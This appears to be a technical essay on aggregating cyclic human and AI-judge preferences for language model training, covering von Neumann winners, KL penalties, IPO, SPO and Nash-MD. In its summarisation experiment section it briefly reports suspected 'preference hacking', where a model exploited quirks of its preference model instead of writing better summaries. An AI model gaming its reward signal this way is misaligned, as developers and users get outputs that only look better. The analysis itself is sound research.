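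When Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions, they no longer found cycles in the overall win rates of any three of the 20 language models. The rankings were still unstable, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank when each of the 20 served in turn as the baseline. This instability can arise without cycles whenever the sizes of the majorities fail to fit a single score, as with D, E and F.

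Their remedy was to compare every model with every other and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results. After a correction for answer length, the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. Scores therefore worked well for ranking whole models, even though the judge's preferences were sometimes cyclic. Preference training is harder because it compares responses to the same prompt, which is where the cycles occurred.

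Later judges have given mixed results. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) measured cycles in judgements of long answers to factual questions and found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. All three judges agreed with human preferences almost equally often, between 68% and 69% of the time, so a judge's accuracy was a poor guide to its consistency. The rates exclude some triples whose first two verdicts already ruled out a cycle, so they are somewhat higher than they would be across all triples.

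*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure, 67.96% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of responses that belong to any group linked by loops, a very sensitive measure. Suppose a judge ranks ten responses consistently, except that it prefers the last to the first. All ten then belong to one looped group, so the rate is 100%, although only 8 of the 120 triples are cyclic. Yu and colleagues also treat a pair as tied when the verdict depends on the order in which the judge sees the two responses, and such ties can link further responses into a loop.

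They regard these loops as a fault in the judge's data. When they removed the comparisons responsible, about a fifth of the total, and trained judges on the rest, the score on the same measure fell from 64.28% to 50.50%. Most of what they removed may have been noise, but agreement with humans improved by only 0.6%.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, offer a different explanation. A language model might behave like a group of raters, each with a consistent ranking, and answer from different rankings on different occasions. To test this, they had seven open-weight models compare every pair of 50 items in each of four subjects: which joke is funnier, whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. They varied the wording and showed each pair in both orders.

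Chawla and colleagues first asked whether one ranking plus random error could explain the choices. If so, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C by at least the larger of the two majorities. They measured how far the choices fell short of this rule and compared the shortfall with that in 1,000 simulated datasets based on a single ranking. The real shortfall was larger in nearly every case, and it remained when they held the wording and the order fixed. This result is stronger than finding a few random cycles, but it is not a count of cycles, because choices can break the rule without forming one, as D, E and F do.

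Some of the violations were still cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five rankings, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores and some chance of choosing by coin flip. In most cases it predicted pairs left out of the fit at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. The same method split human votes on the moral dilemmas into three groups. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, while a second, with 26%, protected doctors, executives and people who obeyed the law.

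A language model's extra rankings can reflect confusion about facts rather than different sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, although there is only one correct order. Chawla and colleagues accept that errors correlated across items could produce the same pattern as several rankings, so their evidence against a single ranking is stronger than their evidence for any particular set of rankings.

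All the judges that Xu, Jahan and Yu tested are more than a year old, so current judges may have quite different rates.

### The missing human data

There are almost no measurements of how often human judgements are cyclic. Detecting a cycle requires comparing at least three responses to the same prompt with one another, so a dataset with only one pair per prompt cannot reveal one, however many people judge that pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines disagreement in two datasets with several raters per pair, MultiPref (189 annotators) and HelpSteer2 (about 1,000). Such data can show how evenly raters split on a pair.

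Some large datasets rule out cycles by design. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human preferences, nearly all of them from SHP-2, a dataset of comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange. In SHP-2, one comment counts as preferred to another if it appeared later but has a higher score. Every comment has a single score, so these preferences can never form a cycle, whatever the readers thought. Jahan and colleagues checked their AI judges for cycles but not the human data.

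Researchers who wanted cyclic examples have made their own. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they follow instructions. It then builds cycles by changing the criterion from pair to pair, for instance by comparing A with B on honesty and B with C on helpfulness. The four test sets contain between 216 and 363 examples each. They can test whether a preference model can represent a cycle, but they don't measure how often people produce one.

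Measuring the consistency of individual raters would take fairly little data. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking a rater's consistency on triples of items that they have already compared in pairs, which avoids asking the same question twice. Testing for majority cycles takes more data, particularly to show that there are none. The null hypothesis in the usual tests is that there is no cycle, so a small dataset will tend to pass whether or not one exists.

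Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead starts by assuming that the majorities do not form a ranking, and accepts a ranking only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. The test requires the same number of independent judgements for every pair. If raters split exactly as they do on D, E and F, with majorities of 60%, 90% and 60%, it needs just over 100 judgements per pair to rule out a cycle at the 5% significance level.

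That would take more than half a million judgements for 100 responses to a single prompt, but only about 32,000 for 100 prompts with three responses each. MultiPref's annotators made about 42,500, so a direct measurement on the smaller scale would need fewer judgements than an existing dataset contains.

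## The preference game and its winner

For the jobless user, the game-theoretic solution is a policy that gives reply A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50%. No other policy wins more than half of its comparisons against this one. Every preference matrix, cyclic or not, has such a policy, and for three responses, finding it takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

### The game

Imagine two players who each choose a policy for the same prompt. Each policy produces one response, a randomly chosen rater compares the two, and the player whose response the rater prefers wins. If the players choose π and π', the first player wins with probability

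P(π ≻ π') = Σ π(y) · π'(y') · P(y ≻ y')

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. A player who always gives A, for instance, beats a player who tosses a coin between B and C 57.5% of the time, the average of 75% and 40%. Munos and colleagues also average this payoff over prompts, but a policy that can answer each prompt freely can treat each one as a separate game.

The players' chances of winning add up to 1, and both choose from the same policies under the same rules. Suppose a cautious player wants the best guarantee against any opponent. Call it

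v = max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

If players could only pick single responses, the best win rate they could guarantee would be 40%, from always giving A. They can guarantee more by randomising. John von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) states that, when both players may randomise, it makes no difference who reveals their policy first. The best win rate a player can guarantee, v, is therefore the same whether they reveal their policy before or after the opponent. Because the game is symmetric, an opponent who reveals first can also guarantee v at best, which leaves the player with 1 − v. So v = 1 − v, and v is one half.

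A policy that achieves this guarantee is a von Neumann winner. If both players use one, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

### Solving it for the twenty raters

Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the policy gives A, B and C. It is enough to check the policy against the three single responses, because its result against any mixture is an average of those. In terms of margins, the conditions are:

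- against A: 0.10c − 0.25b ≥ 0
- against B: 0.25a − 0.15c ≥ 0
- against C: 0.15b − 0.10a ≥ 0

The first condition requires c ≥ 2.5b, the second a ≥ 0.6c, and the third b ≥ ⅔a. Together they give c ≥ 2.5 × ⅔ × 0.6 × c, which simplifies to c ≥ c. All three conditions must therefore hold with equality, so the only solution is a : b : c = 3 : 2 : 5.

The same steps work for any cycle of three. Each response gets a weight proportional to the margin between the other two:

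| Response | Margin between the other two | Weight | Mixture's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.50 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.50 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.65 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50 |

A has the highest Bradley-Terry reward, but the mixture gives it less weight than it gives C. C loses only to B, and B is a risky choice because A beats it so heavily. A's large margin over B therefore increases C's weight rather than A's.

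The weights don't match the raters' first choices either, which are 40% for A, 25% for B and 35% for C. With only these three rankings, a response's weight is 1 minus twice the share of raters who put it second. C gets half the probability because only 25% of raters put it second, even though 40% put it last, more than for any other response.

This can have odd results. If two of the eight raters who rank A over B over C switched to C over A over B, a model trained on the reward without a penalty would go from always giving A to always giving C. The von Neumann winner would change less abruptly, to 10% A, 40% B and 50% C. But C's share would stay the same and B's would double, even though those two raters moved C from last place to first and B from second place to last.

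Munos and colleagues count the equilibrium's gradual change as an advantage. Their example population has three groups of nearly equal size. A small shift in the group sizes flips the reward-based answer but only slightly changes the equilibrium, a nearly even mixture of responses that they consider better aligned with the population's diversity. The mixture does not represent the groups proportionally, though. Each group cares about only one pair of responses, and when the group that prefers the second response to the first shrinks, the third response loses weight.

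For more than three responses, a computer can find the weights by linear programming, which chooses the probabilities that make the worst win rate as high as possible. This requires the whole preference matrix, but a language model can write far too many responses to list, so developers have to approach the equilibrium through training.

### One object with three names

Voting theorists already knew this policy as a maximal lottery, a lottery over candidates that no other lottery beats on average. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Germain Kreweras first considered it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn independently proposed it in 1984 and studied it in more detail. They wanted a way to choose among candidates when majority preferences form a cycle. Two consistency conditions single out maximal lotteries, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and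 Brandt, 2026) extends the proof of this to electorates with a finite number of voters.

Fishburn's more general version allowed other ways of counting a margin, as long as reversing the margin reversed the count. One option is to count only which response wins, so that a 51% majority matters as much as a 99% one. The twenty raters' cycle then becomes rock, paper, scissors, and each response gets a probability of one third. This matters for language models because, as Halpern and colleagues note, many developers reduce the judgements on each pair to a majority verdict before training. A preference model that reproduced those verdicts perfectly would lead to equal thirds rather than 30%, 20% and 50%.

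The name "von Neumann winner" comes from *Contextual Dueling Bandits* by Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015). They studied systems that learn by repeatedly comparing two options, such as a search engine that blends two rankings of results and observes which one users favour. Most earlier work on this problem had assumed that some option beats all the others, but they dropped this assumption and let the system randomise its choices.

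Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, used the von Neumann winner as the goal for learning from arbitrary human preferences. They also noted that an earlier analysis appeared to assume a Condorcet winner, but that this assumption always holds when policies can be random, as they could in that analysis, because at least one policy then beats or ties all the others.

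Munos and colleagues use the third name, the Nash equilibrium of a preference model. The three definitions look slightly different because their payoffs use different scales. Munos and colleagues use P, the probability of winning. Dudík and colleagues score a win as +1 and a loss as −1, which gives an average of 2P − 1, and Halpern and colleagues define maximal lotteries with the same quantity. Doubling every payoff or subtracting a constant doesn't change which policies are best, so the solutions are identical. Vojnović (2026) states this equivalence in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*. It holds for a single prompt with a finite list of responses and no KL penalty.

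### When the answer is a single response

If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner gives it every time, because any policy that sometimes gives something else would lose to the Condorcet winner on average. Conversely, if no pair is tied and the von Neumann winner always gives the same response, that response is the Condorcet winner, because it wins at least half the time against every other response and so must beat them all. Liu and colleagues prove both directions. For D, E and F, the game therefore selects D, which 60% of the raters prefer in each of its comparisons, while the Bradley-Terry reward selects E.

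A response that beats each of the others by even a narrow majority gets all the probability. In one example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, and a fourth gets all the probability by beating them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the raters.

So the game does not always produce more variety or a better compromise than a reward does. Liu and colleagues also describe five raters: two rank G over H over K, and three rank K over G over H. K is the Condorcet winner, so the von Neumann winner always gives K, which two raters rank last. The reward favours G, which everyone ranks first or second.

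If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, the solution must mix at least three responses. A mixture of only two would lose to whichever response beats the other, because that response ties with itself and wins the rest of the time. With ties, there can be several solutions. For example, two tied responses that beat everything else can be mixed in any proportion. Halpern and colleagues note that the solution is unique for almost all sets of margins.

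In larger cycles, some responses can get zero weight. Liu and colleagues give an example in which four responses form a cycle, but the equilibrium gives three of them a third of the weight each and the fourth none. The fourth beats one of the three and loses to the other two, so the equilibrium mixture beats it 56% of the time.

With three raters drawn from the Luce model, Liu and colleagues show that the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses, so a mixture becomes more likely as responses are added. They conclude that game-theoretic training will usually preserve diverse answers. But this variety, like the cycles the same model predicts, comes from having too few raters rather than from lasting disagreement.

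A tiny change in opinion can also switch the equilibrium abruptly between a mixture and a single response. Suppose that in a large population just under half rank A over B over C, 20% rank B over C over A, and the rest rank C over A over B. The von Neumann winner is then a mixture of about 40% A and about 60% C. Once the first group passes one half, A beats both B and C, and the winner becomes 100% A. The reward-based answer can jump after a tiny change too, but at different points.

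### Adding the KL penalty

In practice, developers keep the trained policy close to the reference policy. Munos and colleagues do this by charging each player for moving away from it. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

The second player's payoff has the same form with the roles reversed, so the two still add up to 1.

This game has exactly one equilibrium. Without the penalty, a player who faces the 30-20-50 mixture has many equally good replies, because A, B and C each win half the time against it. The KL penalty is strictly convex, so subtracting it leaves a single best reply to any opponent. If there were two equilibrium policies, both would be best replies to the first, because equilibrium policies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable. Since there is only one best reply, they must be the same policy.

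The equilibrium satisfies a formula that Vojnović also uses:

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

It resembles the formula for reward-based training, with the reward r(y) replaced by y's win rate against the policy itself. π appears on both sides, so we have to solve for it. The table shows the solutions for the twenty raters with two reference policies. One gives the three responses equally often, and the other gives B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each. Percentages are rounded and listed in the order A, B, C.

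| Penalty | Even reference | Reference that favours B |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 35, 32, 33 | 12, 79, 9 |
| τ = 0.1 | 41, 22, 37 | 42, 47, 11 |
| τ = 0.01 | 32, 19, 49 | 36, 20, 45 |
| none | 30, 20, 50 | 30, 20, 50 |

With a large penalty, the policy mostly reproduces the reference. The same twenty opinions lead to B 32% of the time in one case and 79% in the other, so the result now depends on both the raters and what the model tended to write before preference training.

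The strength of the penalty can change which response is most common. With the even reference, A is the most common until τ falls below about 0.07, when C overtakes it. This fits a result in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026). The paper shows that when the cyclic part of the payoff is small relative to the penalty, the equilibrium is close to what a reward-based method would give if each response's reward were its average preference over responses from the reference policy. With an even reference, that average ranks responses by Borda score, which puts A first. A strongly penalised game can therefore behave much like the reward-based method it was meant to replace.

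Munos and colleagues set the penalty strength τ to 0.008 in their summarisation experiments. In the twenty-rater example, that value would give nearly the unpenalised mixture with either reference policy. A real reference policy can be far more lopsided, though, since some responses may be millions of times more likely than others.

The penalties also weaken the original guarantee. The equilibrium policy still scores at least one half when penalties are counted, but it can win less than half of ordinary comparisons, which ignore them. With the even reference and τ = 0.1, always giving A beats the equilibrium policy about 52% of the time. With the reference that favours B and τ = 1, it wins 69% of the time.

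### Different answers to the same prompt

A mixture draws one of its responses at random each time. If a thousand people sent the jobless user's message to a model trained to the unpenalised equilibrium, about 300 would receive consolation, 200 the mixed reply and 500 the list of practical steps. Someone who sent it twice would have a 62% chance of getting two different kinds of reply.

The model picks a reply at random, with no information about which one a particular user would prefer, so a user who wants consolation has the same 50% chance of getting the list as anyone else. If the model could distinguish the groups from the conversation, it could treat them as different prompts and give each group its preferred reply every time.

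The guarantee applies only before a reply is drawn. Once a user has a reply, there is always another that most raters would have preferred. A rival policy can't exploit this because it has to choose its own reply without seeing which one was drawn. The guarantee doesn't settle whether a single person with contradictory preferences should accept a reply chosen by lottery.

The deployed model also has to keep randomising between the answers. Developers can set a language model to favour its likeliest output, and if that setting made the model always give C, 65% of the raters would prefer B. Even if the model does randomise correctly, a head-to-head test may show no improvement, because the mixture wins exactly half of its comparisons with a model that always gives A. The difference appears only when each is compared with other models. For example, a model that always gives C wins 60% of its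 comparisons with the model that always gives A, but only half of its comparisons with the mixture.

Koriyama and Liang object that this kind of protection is pessimistic because the game prepares a policy for the worst possible opponent. They doubt that this is always the right aim for a model that faces users rather than adversaries. The voting interpretation is a better reason to want this protection. If the twenty raters voted between the winning policy and any proposed replacement, each judging one randomly drawn response per policy, the replacement would be expected to win no more than half of their votes.

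## Training a policy toward the equilibrium

Developers training a real language model toward the equilibrium can use only the responses it produces during training. This line of work began with two methods published in 2024, Nash-MD (from Munos and colleagues) and Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO, from Swamy and colleagues). Both train a policy against an opponent that they update during training. With a fixed opponent, the policy ends up close to the choice under Borda's rule rather than the equilibrium.

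### Learning the preference matrix

Nash-MD begins with a preference model, which compares two responses at a time. Munos and colleagues built theirs from a language model prompted to pick the better of two summaries of a text by answering 1 or 2. They applied the logistic function to one number from its output to get the probability P(y ≻ y') that y is preferred to y'. Each recorded comparison adds −log P(winner ≻ loser) to the training loss. Reward models use the same loss, but they must compute the probability from the difference between two scores.

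With enough data and a flexible network, the penalty is smallest when the preference model predicts the true share of raters who prefer one response to the other. For the twenty raters, those shares are 75%, 65% and 60%, and the average penalty is 0.628 per comparison. The best Bradley-Terry scores give an average penalty of 0.685, only slightly below the 0.693 from predicting a coin flip every time.

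The difference was much smaller on real data. After training on 92,820 comparisons of summaries, the preference model agreed with human raters on about 78% of test pairs at its best, compared with about 76% for a reward model of the same size. The test doesn't show whether cyclic preferences contributed to the gap.

### Training against a fixed opponent

A basic training step makes each response more or less common according to its win rate against the opponent:

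π_new(y) is proportional to π(y) · e^(η · P(y ≻ opponent))

Here η is the step size. Suppose the policy and its opponent both give A, B and C equally often, and that η = 1. A wins 55% of its comparisons with the opponent, B wins 46.7% and C wins 48.3%. The new policy gives A 35.0% of the time, B 32.2% and C 32.8%.

The policy has moved toward A, although the equilibrium gives A only 30% of the time and C 50%. This happens because win rates against an even mixture rank responses by Borda score, and A has the highest. If the opponent never changes, every later step moves the policy further toward A. After 50 such steps, the policy gives A 95% of the time, and a model that always gives C would beat it in 59% of comparisons.

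A KL penalty stops the policy partway, at

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(P(y ≻ opponent)/τ)

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, aims for this policy. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as ordinary RLHF, except that the reward is a response's expected win rate against the reference policy. More generally, the win rate is measured against whichever policy wrote the responses that raters compared.

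IPO needs neither a reward model nor new responses during training. For each recorded comparison with winner w and loser l, it adds the penalty

(log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] − 1/(2τ))²

Each comparison therefore pulls the log-odds of the winner over the loser, relative to the reference policy, toward 1/(2τ). When 75% of raters prefer A to B, three quarters of their comparisons pull the log-odds of A over B toward 1/(2τ) and one quarter toward −1/(2τ), so the average is 0.25/τ, the margin divided by τ. Like HodgeRank, IPO thus fits score differences to margins by least squares and drops the cyclic part.

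The table compares IPO with the equilibrium of the penalised game for the twenty raters. Both use a reference policy that gives A, B and C equal probability, and IPO also uses this policy as the opponent. Percentages are rounded and listed in the order A, B, C.

| Penalty | Fixed opponent (IPO) | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 35, 32, 33 | 35, 32, 33 |
| τ = 0.1 | 51, 22, 26 | 41, 22, 37 |
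| τ = 0.01 | 100, 0, 0 | 32, 19, 49 |

As the penalty weakens, IPO moves toward always giving A.

IPO was a response to a different problem, which arises in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy directly on comparisons but still assumes the Bradley-Terry model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that DPO can end up with too little regularisation and always give the same response. If every rater prefers one response to another, no finite gap between Bradley-Terry scores is large enough, whereas IPO's target gap is never above 1/(2τ). IPO also favours the majority's choice less strongly when majorities are modest. At τ = 0.1, it gives A 51% of the time, compared with 91% for a Bradley-Terry reward, whose scores are about four times as large.

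A fixed opponent can also cause problems when the preferences contain no cycle. In the D, E and F example, E wins 60% of its comparisons against an opponent that gives each response equally often, and D wins 57%, so IPO favours E even though D beats both of the others. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no single choice of opponent always makes the Condorcet winner rank first, but for any particular set of preferences with a Condorcet winner, some opponent does. In this example, if the opponent gives D and E 40% of the time each and F 20%, D wins 56% of its comparisons and E wins 54%. Choosing such an opponent requires knowing something about the preferences in advance.

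### Changing the opponent

To remedy this, developers can use the latest policy as the next opponent, but the policy can overshoot badly if they rerun IPO to completion each time. For the twenty raters with an even reference and τ = 0.01, the policy gives A more than 99% of the time after the first round, C after the second and B after the third, and then returns to A. At τ = 0.1, the swings gradually shrink and the policy settles at the equilibrium.

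Chen and colleagues prove that repeated IPO can oscillate in this way under cyclic preferences if the updates are aggressive and most comparisons come from the latest policy. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence, and find similar behaviour in DPO. When preferences form a clear ranking, the same feedback loop can instead make the policy collapse onto a few responses.

Taking small steps prevents the sudden jumps, but the policy can still circle. Suppose the twenty-rater policy takes small steps against its current self, with no KL penalty:

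- C gains when A is more than 1.5 times as common as B.
- A loses when C is more than 2.5 times as common as B.
- B gains when C is more than 1.67 times as common as A.

Starting from equal shares, A takes share from B, which helps C. C then grows until A starts to shrink, and eventually B recovers. With very small steps, the policy keeps following the same loop. A's share varies between 15% and 48%, B's between 8% and 37%, and C's between 32% and 68%.

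The policy circles the equilibrium without getting closer to it. The equilibrium policy wins exactly half of its comparisons with any mixture of A, B and C, so the win rates don't move the policy toward it overall. The first step of size 1 raised the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy from 0.0690 to 0.0696, so steps of that size make the policy spiral slowly outward.

### Averaging the policies

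Although the policy circles, its average over time approaches the equilibrium. With η = 1, each step changes the logarithm of the ratio of A to B by

½ · (0.5 − the current probability of C)

The ratio of A to B rises while C's share is below 50% and falls while it is above 50%. Whenever the ratio returns to its starting value, the rises and falls have cancelled, so C's share has averaged exactly 50%. By the same reasoning, A's share averages 30% when the ratio of C to B returns to its starting value, and B's share averages 20% when the ratio of A to C does.

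Swamy and colleagues prove a general version using regret, which measures how much better a learner would have done by playing the best single policy in hindsight. In a no-regret algorithm, the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. A learner that plays itself wins exactly half the time, so when its average regret is near zero, no single policy can win much more than half the time against the average of its earlier versions.

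The update in this section, known as Hedge, is one such algorithm. With three responses, 10,000 rounds and a step size of about 0.03, a standard bound implies that no rival beats the average policy more than 50.8% of the time.

Earlier methods usually trained two policies against each other, which doubles the memory and often makes training unstable. Swamy and colleagues show that one is enough. Imagine two learners that start with the same policy and follow the same update rule. Because the game is symmetric, they see the same win rates and make the same change, so they remain identical after every round. A single learner that compares its own responses with one another produces exactly the same sequence of policies. (If the algorithm makes random choices, the two imaginary learners have to share them.)

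In practice, SPO draws several responses from the current policy, compares them in pairs and rewards each one with its win rate against the others. If the policy produces A, A, B and C, each A gets 0.55, C gets 0.52 and B gets 0.38. If it produces A, A, A and C, C gets 0.60 and each A gets 0.47. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use these rewards. The method requires extra comparisons, six for every four responses.

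A reward model retrained often enough on the latest responses would behave in much the same way, and Swamy and colleagues suggest that this might also reach the von Neumann winner on average. When they tried it on a small problem, very frequent retraining made learning unstable.

The guarantee applies to the average policy, which is awkward to deploy because a developer would have to store many versions of the model and pick one at random for each answer. In practice, SPO instead returns whichever version does best on validation data. That choice is reasonable if the preferences form a ranking, but if they contain a cycle, the best version depends on which policies it is compared with, and the guarantee doesn't cover the version chosen. Swamy and colleagues point out that another algorithm, optimistic mirror descent, can make the latest policy converge as well.

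If one policy beats every other by a clear margin, the average policy in self-play approaches it at a rate of about 1/T after T rounds, faster than the usual 1/√T. The proof also requires that no other pair has a larger margin, so it doesn't cover the D, E and F example, where E beats F by far more than D beats either.

### Mixing in the reference policy

Nash-MD makes the latest policy converge, so developers can discard the earlier ones. Each round starts by blending the current policy with the reference policy:

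π_mix(y) is proportional to π(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ)

This is a geometric mixture, in which a response is rare if either policy almost never gives it. The mixture serves as both the opponent and the starting point for the next step:

π_new(y) is proportional to π_mix(y) · e^(η · P(y ≻ π_mix))

If the policy and the reference both start with equal probabilities, so does their mixture, and the first step with η = 1 produces the same 35.0%, 32.2% and 32.8% as before. Later rounds differ because the mixing keeps pulling the policy back toward equal probabilities while the win rates move it around the loop.

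Munos and colleagues turn this into a convergence proof. Let D_t be the KL divergence between the equilibrium of the penalised game and the policy after t rounds. Then

D_(t+1) ≤ (1 − ητ) · D_t + 2η²

Mixing removes a fraction ητ of the distance, and overshooting adds at most 2η². The step adds nothing else because, once penalties count, the equilibrium policy does at least as well as the mixture. If the step size in round t + 1 is 2/(τ(t + 2)), counting t from zero, then after T rounds

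D_T ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1))

Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves this bound, which is what O(1/T) convergence means.

Under this schedule, the reference policy has a weight of 100% in the first opponent, 67% in the second and 50% in the third. The first round therefore gives exactly the IPO solution, and each later round is closer to self-play. For the twenty raters with τ = 0.1, the policy is 51% A, 22% B and 26% C after one round. After five rounds it is about 46% A, 19% B and 34% C, approaching the equilibrium of 41%, 22% and 37%.

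The bound is very loose when the penalty is weak. With τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used for their language models, it still allows a divergence of about 12.5 after 10,000 rounds. In the twenty-rater example, the policy's divergence from the equilibrium is only about 0.07 before any training.

Self-play with a KL penalty can also converge without a mixed opponent. Munos and colleagues note that the known convergence guarantee for one such algorithm gets worse as the smallest probability the reference policy gives any response shrinks. This is a serious weakness for language models, which give most long answers a tiny probability. The bound for Nash-MD doesn't depend on that smallest probability.

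### Applying Nash-MD to a language model

The formula updates every response at once, which is impossible when the responses cannot be listed. Nash-MD-PG, the version for neural networks, uses policy gradients, which adjust a network according to the responses it samples. It draws y from the current policy and y' from the opponent, then changes the network's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(y) · [P(y ≻ y') − ½ − τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

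The gradient ∇ log π(y) points toward parameters that make y more likely. If the model draws A, the update makes A more likely when the opponent draws B (a margin of 0.25) and less likely when the opponent draws C (a margin of −0.10). The last term applies the KL penalty.

This version differs from the one in the proof in two ways, and the convergence theorem covers neither. First, the weight of the reference policy in the opponent is a separate constant β that no longer depends on the step size. Setting β = 0 gives self-play, and β = 1 gives training against the fixed reference policy. Second, because sampling from a geometric mixture of whole responses is impractical, Munos and colleagues mix the two models' predictions one token at a time, which produces a slightly different opponent.

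Munos and colleagues note that an online version of IPO, which keeps collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses, approximates the equilibrium through self-play. IPO's squared penalty can therefore lead to either a Borda-like rule or the equilibrium, depending on where the comparisons come from.

### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested these variants on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained every model for 10,000 steps, starting from the same fine-tuned model, which was also the reference policy. To compare two models, they had PaLM 2 Large, which is much bigger than the preference model used in training, judge 2,000 pairs of summaries. The table shows how often it preferred each variant's summaries to those of an RLHF model trained on a Bradley-Terry reward. The sampling error is at most 2.3 percentage points either way.

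| Opponent during training | Preferred to the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play, β = 0) | 48.9% |
| Mixture, β = 0.125 | 59.8% |
| Mixture, β = 0.25 | 51.9% |
| Mixture, β = 0.375 | 56.1% |
| Mixture, β = 0.5 | 50.1% |
| Mixture, β = 0.625 | 43.6% |
| Mixture, β = 0.75 | 28.4% |
| Starting model (β = 1) | 14.8% |

The clearest result is that training against a fixed opponent worked poorly. The model trained only to beat the starting model did so 94.3% of the time, less often than any other trained model in the experiment. The RLHF model beat the starting model 99.0% of the time. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", meaning that the model trained against the fixed opponent exploited quirks of the preference model instead of writing better summaries.

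The KL penalty may be a simpler explanation. Once a model wins 94% of the time, its win rate can't rise much further. At τ = 0.008, raising the win rate to 98% is worthwhile only if it increases the KL divergence by less than 5. In self-play the opponent improves too, so better summaries continue to earn a reward.

The evidence that Nash-MD beats RLHF is weaker. The best variant won 59.8% of the time, but the neighbouring setting, β = 0.25, won only 51.9%. This gap suggests that some of the difference comes from chance in training, and picking the best of several variants on the same test exaggerates its lead. Plain self-play did no better than RLHF.

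The results also depended heavily on the judge. By the measure used in training, the best variant scored 76.9% against the RLHF model, and self-play scored 74.1%. When PaLM 2 was the judge, the best variant lost most of its advantage and self-play lost all of it.

Munos and colleagues say the experiment isn't a fair comparison of the two approaches. One relied on a preference model and the other on a reward model, so any difference in the quality of those models affects the result. They did little tuning and meant the experiment to show that the method can work in practice. In the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) still cite the 59.8% figure for Nash learning and name its harder optimisation problem as the main drawback.

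The experiment also provides little evidence about cycles. The variant with β = 0.125 beat all 13 other models, so it was a Condorcet winner among them. The results do contain a cycle, in which RLHF beats self-play, self-play beats a model with averaged parameters, and that model beats RLHF. But all three majorities are about 51%, well within the sampling error.

The model with averaged parameters came from Nash-EMA, a variant whose opponent uses a moving average of the network's past parameters. Keeping this average takes less memory than storing every past policy, but averaging the parameters of neural networks is not the same as averaging their policies. The Nash-EMA models won between 32% and 51% of their comparisons with RLHF.

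### The control experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, and left language models to later work. They compared it with a Bradley-Terry reward model that they kept retraining on new comparisons, which is a stronger baseline than the usual reward model that is fitted only once.

One test had the same structure as the twenty-rater example, with three options and a majority cycle. SPO came very close to the von Neumann winner across a range of margins, while the policy trained on the reward model usually settled on a single option. The reported SPO result is the average choice over 50 million training steps, so it confirms the theory about averages but doesn't show what the final policy chose.

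A second cyclic test used a simulated four-legged robot. The preference compared where two runs ended, with 70% of the weight on direction and 30% on distance from the centre. A run lost on direction to any run that ended in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, so every direction had another that beat it. Because all directions are equivalent, the von Neumann winner should spread its runs evenly around the circle. During training, the robot covered the whole circle at a radius of about 10, but it did so by moving steadily from one direction to the next. The average policy was therefore about right, but the current policy kept cycling through directions instead of spreading its runs evenly.

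The remaining tests had no cycles. When the preferred run was the one with the higher true reward, SPO learned as quickly as the reward-model method or faster. When the experimenters flipped some of the judgements at random, SPO did about as well as the reward-model method on some tasks but noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out random errors across many comparisons, whereas this version of SPO used each noisy judgement directly. Human judgements are noisy too, so this result favours learning some model of the preferences first, as Nash-MD does.

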